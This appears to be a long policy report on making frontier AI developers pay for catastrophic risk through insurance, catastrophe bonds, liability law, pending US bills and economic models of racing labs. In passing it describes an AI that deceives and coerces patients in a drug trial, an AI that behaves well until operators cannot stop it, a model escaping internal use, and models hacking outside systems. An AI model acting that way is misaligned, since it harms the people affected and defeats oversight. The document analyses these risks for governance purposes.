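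Insurers may also find it cheaper to protect a customer from lawsuits than to prevent accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout would reduce this temptation by making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes and requiring more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want disclosure, and in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) they admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. The two sides disagree about how useful insurers could become, but neither expects the market alone to make frontier AI safe.

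Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and a firm could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, as the largest companies often do. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover on the ordinary market to cost 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit, with little or no cover available far above $500 million.

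The government would therefore encourage AI firms to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurers to share the risk in a joint pool. Mutuals have the best record of preventing losses, because their members benefit directly and can watch one another. But the members of an AI mutual would be racing one another, and they might all prefer lenient rules. Trout also notes that a monopoly insurer may want to keep industry standards low under a negligence rule, because courts judge a defendant's care largely by what the rest of the industry does.

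Even a strict insurer would have only its own money at stake. On a $2 billion policy, cutting the probability of an accident by one percentage point saves the insurer $20 million in expected payouts. It could still demand a much more expensive precaution, because the developer would pay for it, but it would have little financial reason to insist on one.

### The nuclear precedent

US utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which concentrated liability on plant operators, required them to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk. Congress later made the operators jointly responsible for much of the cost above their individual insurance.

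The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge when it finds problems, and its ratings broadly agree with those of the official regulator. It also seems to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 analysis of premiums implied that insurers expected about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one for every 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Some of this accuracy may have been luck, because an insurer that knows very little will also charge a high premium.

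The government set its own fees much more crudely, multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could therefore reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully (Trout).

Trout credits insurers with a good part of the large fall in critical safety incidents at American plants. But the insurers worked alongside a public regulator and the industry's own inspection body, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement they caused. The insurance pool has also stayed small, and the most it will pay has not risen substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. The pool shows that insurers can monitor a dangerous industry closely while covering only the first part of a disaster.

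Copying this system for AI could also speed up development. Congress wanted nuclear power to grow, and the act helped by removing a risk that had kept utilities out. AI firms are already building without such protection, and they would have another reason to hurry if the government promised to cover their largest losses for a flat fee.

### Catastrophe bonds

Besides buying insurance, firms can sell catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how one would work for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which becomes available to pay for the damage. Regulators could require every frontier developer to have a minimum amount of this cover.

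AI developers could use catastrophe bonds, as Alphabet has already done for earthquake cover. The money is set aside in advance, so it would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. Investors worldwide have far more money than insurers do, and the interest they demanded would give the public a rough estimate of the risk.

Earthquakes suit these bonds because seismologists can quickly agree where one struck and how strong it was. AI's part in a pandemic would be much harder to establish, and investors would have an incentive to prolong the dispute. A bond that paid out for any severe pandemic, whatever its cause, would avoid that dispute, but its price would reflect the risk of natural outbreaks and would hardly change when a developer became more careful.

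Bondholders also have less power than an insurer to inspect the firm or change its behavior between bond issues. And the price would leave out the risk of human extinction. Investors demand extra interest for the chance of losing their money, but they would demand none for the chance of extinction, because the loss would make no difference to them if they were dead.

### A government insurer

In 2024 Trout proposed making the government the insurer of last resort. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. The government would estimate that risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers.

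The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method devised by the psychologist Drazen Prelec that pays people for answers that prove more common than predicted. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The main part of the score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 30 percent choose "one in a thousand" when the average prediction was 20 percent, each of them scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. If the two figures were reversed, each would score about −0.41. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so honesty is the best strategy as long as most others are honest.

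Developers would still want to report low risks to keep their fees down. Trout would make sure most respondents were independent experts, and might leave out a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. These are sensible protections against lying, but honest estimates could still be wrong, and experts who disagreed could not settle the matter by consulting past accidents. If they put the chance of the $5 trillion accident at 0.1 percent per training run, the fee would be $5 billion. At 1 percent it would be $50 billion, enough to stop most projects.

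This approach could also repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Fees based on the answers would encourage developers to train smaller models, but would not reward greater care at the same size. To reward care, the experts would have to assess each firm separately, and the people who know most about a firm's precautions usually work there.

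Ordinary insurance collects money from many customers to pay the few who suffer a loss. A fee for the risk of extinction cannot work that way, because nobody would be left to compensate, so it is a tax rather than insurance. Trout accepts that the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge meant to equal the harm a decision imposes on others.

A tax can influence a firm as well as a premium can, and the government would not need to save the proceeds for victims. Trout would spend them on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. In its standard form, the formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project would receive $25 million if five developers each gave $1 million, but only $5 million if one developer gave the whole $5 million. This would encourage firms to pay for research that their rivals can also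 use, which otherwise gains them little.

The scheme is weaker at keeping the fee at the right level. A private insurer that charges too little will eventually lose money on claims, and can then raise its prices. The government would get no such warning that its fee for extinction risk was too low. Developers would press for a lower fee every year, and the lack of a catastrophe so far would always seem to support their case.

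## Liability rules meant to reach losses no firm can pay

Victims can ask a court to make a company pay for an accident without an official having set a fee in advance, and a company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to take care beforehand. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so ordinary damages cannot make a firm account for the full cost of a $5 trillion accident. One proposed solution would charge firms for catastrophic risk when their models cause smaller accidents. Another would make the whole industry cover damages that a single firm cannot pay. Both work only if victims can first win an ordinary case.

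### What a victim must prove today

In the 2024 RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey examine how American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, applies to developers whose models cause great harm or help someone else cause it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concludes that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers currently.

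To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. As an article in Lawfare explains, a developer owes this duty to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, so someone who caught an engineered virus could sue without ever having used its chatbot. But the duty covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a cyberattack froze people's bank accounts without damaging any property, they might have no claim.

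Causation is often harder to prove. Suppose a developer cut its testing short and an attacker later used the model to shut down a power grid. The victims would have to show that proper testing would have prevented the attack, perhaps by leading the developer to find and block the dangerous ability.

Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Victims do not always have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, and courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though a federal trial court ruled in 2025 that it does, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Ramakrishnan points out that this law covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply if a thief stole a model from the developer's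 servers, or if a model escaped while the developer was still using it internally.

Strict liability makes even a careful party pay for the harm it causes. It applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

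### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development as they treat blasting. Weil thinks negligence law misses an important danger. A model may do harm that no known precaution would have prevented, and then the victim cannot name a reasonable step that the developer skipped.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as courts have said a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also repeats Shavell's point that negligence can encourage more care than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt the developer. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would go bankrupt whether an accident cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the release that risks the smaller loss.

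Weil's second step is meant for harms too large for a developer to pay for. Courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation, but normally only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would drop that condition for AI and use these damages to charge firms for catastrophic risks they have created, before a catastrophe makes it impossible to collect.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe. A system willing to deceive patients might have done something far worse, so Weil would have the court estimate the catastrophic risk that a reasonable developer would have seen at the time of release.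 Each patient would receive a share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the patient's punitive award. N is the expected harm from disasters too large for a court award to compensate. CP is the patient's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe for all injuries. EP measures how closely the patient's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries. The measure is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent.

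Suppose the system carried a one in a million chance of human extinction. With extinction valued at $8,000 trillion, as before, N is $8 billion. Suppose also that there was a 10 percent chance that the trial would injure 100 patients, each with losses of $2 million. The developer should then have expected to pay $20 million in compensation. Half the patients suffer because the system deceived them, an injury with a measure of 0.9. The others suffer from ordinary dosing errors, with a measure of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The awards are:

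- for each deceived patient, $8 billion × (2 ÷ 20) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = $1.44 billion
- for each patient with a dosing error, $8 billion × (2 ÷ 20) × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = $160 million

The punitive awards come to $80 billion, ten times the expected harm, because the developer had only one chance in ten of having to pay. Its expected punitive bill before the release was therefore $8 billion, and it had a reason to spend up to that amount to remove the extinction risk.

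Anthropic could have paid $80 billion out of the cash it held in June. But if the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $800 billion, nearly the full value of the $900 billion firm in the earlier examples. Above that level the firm could not pay the extra damages, and the original problem would return. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, but insurers sell far too little cover to make up the difference. The scheme therefore works best for catastrophic risks that are already very small.

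### Preventing only the visible accidents

The measures EP and EA are included because a precaution can prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer might add a filter that catches fraud in clinical trials but leaves the model just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. If punitive damages depended only on the number of injured patients, the developer would see the filter as an excellent investment.

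Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. If the filter halved the chance of the accident to 5 percent, expected compensation would fall to $10 million, but each punitive award would double, so the developer's expected punitive damages would stay at $8 billion until it reduced the extinction risk itself.

That works only if the jury knows how likely the accident was. Weil suggests estimating total compensation from the harm the system actually did, which is much easier. But a jury that used the $200 million figure would award $8 billion. The developer would then have expected to pay a tenth of that, or $800 million. The filter would cut that expected payment to $400 million, so this method would reward the behavior the formula is supposed to discourage.

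Even if the estimates were perfect, a developer that prevented every visible accident would pay nothing. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the scheme would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller incidents. This gap is serious because an AI system that behaved well until its operators could no longer stop it would give no warning.

To estimate the catastrophic risk, Weil would have outside evaluators list the ways a model could cause a disaster, then test whether the model was capable of each one and how likely it was to try. The sum of these risks would be a minimum estimate, since the list would be incomplete. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely and thinks firms might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Trout also warns that punishing a company for harm that never happened may violate the Constitution's guarantee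 of due process.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that other ways of governing AI face the same difficulty in estimating catastrophic risk. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers a tax or a mandatory fee, but it is less convincing against a rule that requires certain tests, because a regulator can decide that a test is worthwhile without calculating the chance of extinction.

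### Making rivals share the bill

Under what Friedman calls shared residual liability, the other frontier firms would have to pay whatever damages the responsible firm could not. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman bases the idea on the insurance guaranty funds that American states run, to which insurers contribute when one of them fails.

Suppose five frontier firms are each worth $900 billion. If one caused the $5 trillion accident, it would pay $900 billion and the other four could pay up to $3.6 trillion. That would leave $500 billion unpaid instead of $4.1 trillion. The disaster would probably reduce the value of every firm's shares, though, which would make the gap larger.

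The responsible firm already stands to lose everything, so the scheme gives it no new reason to take care, but it gives the other firms a reason to help reduce that firm's risk. A measure that cuts one firm's chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth up to $9 billion to that firm, and under the scheme it would also be worth about $9 billion to each of the other four. Together, all five firms would pay up to $45 billion for it, close to the $50 billion it is worth to society.

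In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects firms to respond by watching one another and agreeing to share safety tools. They might also agree to minimum safety practices and outside audits, or set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Rivals could be good inspectors because they know the technology and would lose a great deal if they missed something.

Sharing the bill would also make joint research more attractive. The $20 billion safety program in the earlier example would save the firm that paid for it $22.5 billion instead of $4.5 billion, so a single firm might fund it alone. But each of the others would save the same amount without paying, so all five might wait for someone else to start. Firms would also be tempted to leave the inspection of a rival to others.

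Careful firms could also lose everything because of a careless one. Friedman suggests estimating each firm's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures reflect a company's size much more than how careful it is, so a cautious company with many customers could owe more than a reckless start-up.

The scheme could even weaken a firm's reason to make its own models safe. If each of the other four firms had a 2 percent chance of causing the $5 trillion accident, the chance that one of them would ruin the firm, whatever it did, would be nearly 8 percent. The most the firm would pay to cut its own risk by one percentage point would fall from $9 billion to about $8.3 billion. That reduction is small compared with what the other firms might contribute, but only if they do contribute.

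Friedman would consider exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which bars firms from conspiring to limit competition. But companies that met to discuss testing could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that new competitors could not afford. The exemption would have to be narrow, and someone outside the industry would need to watch how firms used it.

Friedman's main protection against recklessness is that the responsible firm must run out of money before other firms pay. But Friedman worries that bankrupting a firm could interrupt valuable safety work or send its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. Other firms might therefore lend it the money before it goes bankrupt, and it would have to repay them.

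### Objections to relying on courts

Shared liability does not address the risk of human extinction, because no court would be left to collect damages. Only Weil's scheme is meant to address that risk, and a smaller accident has to happen before it can apply. Both schemes also work only if victims can win in court.

Judges sometimes relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless, as they did for many asbestos victims. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a ship's captain refused to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered full damages.

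A court might be equally lenient with victims of an AI-assisted attack, but they would still need evidence that the attacker used a particular model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users ask, but it has no such records once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Liability could therefore encourage developers to publish weights, which is the riskier kind of release. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a template for a state bill that would make developers strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from published weights. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show which model caused the harm.

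Cases can take years, while companies release new models every few months. A firm that expects to pay in five years still has a reason to be careful now. But courts cannot announce new rules until a suitable case reaches them, so developers may not know what to expect. Ramakrishnan adds that a firm awaiting a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

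Liability can also discourage firms from looking for danger, because a test that reveals a problem may later help a victim prove that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI because society depends on developers to discover many of the risks. Possible remedies include extra damages for companies that failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for such problems.

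In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but now thinks that dangerous abilities are emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can improve welfare. But when research can be aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and direct regulation may do better.

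Legislatures can also limit what companies owe. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses offering developers immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. This could improve safety if the audits were demanding, but it would remove the threat of damages that both liability schemes depend on. Weil warns that if a country chose strict liability instead, developers might move abroad and keep few assets where victims could reach them. Treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments would help.

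### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

The best-known lawsuits over physical harm from AI concern individual deaths. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, so no higher court will decide in that case whether a chatbot is a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Users and families filed seven more suits against the company on one day in November 2025, and another in December concerned a man who killed his mother.

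These cases will help show what courts expect of a careful developer, but they offer little guidance on how a court would handle a pandemic with millions of victims.

California has made suing somewhat easier by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill for states that would classify frontier models as products. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

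Other federal proposals would restrict the states. A bipartisan draft from June would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were discussing a duty of care that the commerce secretary could enforce by demanding proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The September draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

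Support for liability grew after companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, but most Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China (Roll Call 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

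A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

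Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported. They take control in January 2027, but President Trump, who has urged restraint in regulating AI, could veto any bill they pass.

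## How a contest between firms changes the speed each chooses

Competition would make frontier firms hurry even if they paid in full for any harm they caused, because part of what the winner gains is what its rivals lose. Economists have modeled such contests since about 1980, often as races to patent an invention. Models of AI development add the possibility of a disaster that would harm every competitor, whichever one caused it.

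### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

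Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the cost:

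s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because it is less likely to win and so its own shortcuts are less likely to matter.

Knowing more about skill usually makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, since it has little hope of winning otherwise. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and a close rival makes it reckless. For a race with µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

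| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Under those conditions, only weak teams take big risks, and they rarely win when there are many competitors. At µ = 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

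The result about the number of teams applies to companies better than the result about what teams know of each other. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), firms can change speed at any time, and secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

### Racing at an expected loss

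In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive earlier and is more likely to be disastrous.

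They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, each firm expects to lose but races anyway "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows why this is rational. Five firms, each worth $900 billion, compete for a prize of $1 trillion. If all five race, there is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes every firm worthless. Each firm has a one in five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so on average it can expect:

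- a gain of 0.4 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $80 billion
- a loss of 0.6 × $900 billion = $540 billion

The race costs each firm $460 billion on average, and all five would be better off if nobody raced. But suppose one firm leaves and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 58 percent. That firm now has no chance of the prize and expects to lose $522 billion, so it does better by staying. Leaving would be the better choice only if it brought the probability below about 51 percent. A firm so far ahead that its departure would slow everyone might lower the probability that much, but one of five similar firms probably would not.

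Competitive pressure could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, without assuming they are hypocrites. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure to cut safety.

The model also complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In a market beyond the critical size, extra resources make AGI less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would give a few companies even more power. The model alone also cannot show whether today's industry is above or below the critical size.

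### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast three competing labs would move from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a large commercial prize. Labs that reach the more advanced AI earlier are more likely to win the prize.

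Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month totals 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to make later models less dangerous, but it also means more months spent running dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, slowing down from racing speed reduces the danger overall. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add danger, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

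Let V be the cut in total hazard if every lab took one more month. A lab that delays alone achieves only V/N of that, because the other labs carry on as before. It also loses r by waiting longer for its money, and κ(N−1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition for accepting the delay:

V > Nr + κ(N−1)π

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
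- r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much less the owners value money for each month they must wait. Gan uses 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year.
- κ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which one month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival. Gan uses 0.075, so a month's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year's lead by about 2.5.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs would be worth together after avoiding a catastrophe. Gan uses 0.5.

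Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, nobody gets ahead and the labs count the whole hazard. They accept another month of delay whenever V is above r, which is 0.25 percent. If each lab decides for itself but the prize does not depend on speed, the hurdle rises to Nr = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent, because each lab counts only its share of the hazard it adds. Gan calls this effect the hazard externality. The contest adds another 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times its level under the common rule. A racing lab would refuse a month's delay even if the same delay by all three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 73 percent.

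Gan's results for the whole period are:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
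| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With two labs the hurdle is 5 percent a month, and with four it is 10.6 percent. Four labs put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if all the labs go at the same speed. If each lab adds its own danger, each may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

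The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff without counting harm to anyone else, yet it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. In this scenario, the labs' failure to act together does far more damage than their indifference to outsiders.

That conclusion depends on labs losing little by waiting. The model leaves out their revenue and expenses during that time, and 3 percent a year is a low discount rate for such a risky business. Anthropic, with roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, could hardly take 69 months to reach a goal it could reach in 18. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, and in it the rule lowers the probability only to 47 percent.

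### How much of the danger the contest explains

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when labs race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If Gan first removes the reward for arriving early, the probability falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan instead first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

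The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will give up three times as much safety for the same reward. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also reports the average, and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous scenario:

| Contest's share of the gap | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
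| Hazard externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality explains more than the contest does, and the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21.

These figures rest on judgment and assumption and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs by judgment for a worked example. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and chose the value of κ that produces this split. The contest accounts for most of the 8.3 percent hurdle because Gan fitted it to explain whatever discounting and the hazard externality did not.

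If the discount rate were 20 percent a year, r would be about 1.67 percent a month. Those two forces would then contribute 5 percent, and the contest would have to contribute only about 3.3 percent.

Labs might also race at that speed because they think the danger is small. In Gan's model, if racing carries less than about a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, discounting and the hazard externality alone push the labs past the assumed speed. Surveys that Gan cites put the median AI researcher's estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. Still, a lab whose managers believed such a figure might hurry even without a prize for being first, so the speed at which firms move does not prove that competition is the cause.

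People in the industry can at least judge whether the fitted κ is plausible. It implies that a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, against 33 percent if all three are level. That advantage seems modest for an industry that produces several generations of models in a year. If a head start mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49 percent risk. If it mattered twice as much, the risk would be 81 percent.

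### Extra safety, restraint by one lab and open publication

Additional safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe less when labs are racing. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, not to slow the race.

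A single lab lowers the probability only a little by holding back. If one adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly, because in their model its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals may speed up in response to slight restraint if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway.

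Gan finds that complete openness would slow the labs to the common rule's pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would count the whole hazard its work added. The hurdle would fall to r even without an imposed rule.

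Real openness is much less complete than the model assumes. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best ideas can still hope to win with them. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out, and people who want to build weapons. Publishing everything would probably be a reckless policy. The result is more useful for showing how much of the firms' hurry comes from private knowledge.

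### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In Gan's model, greater danger gives a lab a reason to slow down, even if the reason is too weak. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can remove that reason altogether. Tan's two competitors are each deciding whether to deploy an AGI before the other does. Let V now stand for the value of a safe AGI and q for the probability that it is safe. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each competitor D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

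- for the leader, q × V − (1 − q) × D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − q) × D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − q) × D, appears in both. When a competitor compares leading with following, it cancels out.

Suppose the AGI is worth $200 billion, costs $100 billion to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each firm $900 billion. The leader expects to lose $120 billion and the follower $180 billion, so leading is better by $60 billion. If a catastrophe would instead cost each firm $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $940 billion and the follower $1 trillion, so leading is still better by $60 billion.

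Tan calls the range of AGI values in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, a firm will rush to deploy once the AGI is worth more than I ÷ q, or $125 billion, but deployment is profitable on average only above (I + (1 − q) × D) ÷ q, or $350 billion. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to $5 trillion lifts the upper limit to $1,375 billion and does not change the lower limit, so the region widens as the cost of a catastrophe rises. This result does not depend on limited liability, because the cost would cancel out even if each firm's owners had to bear all of it.

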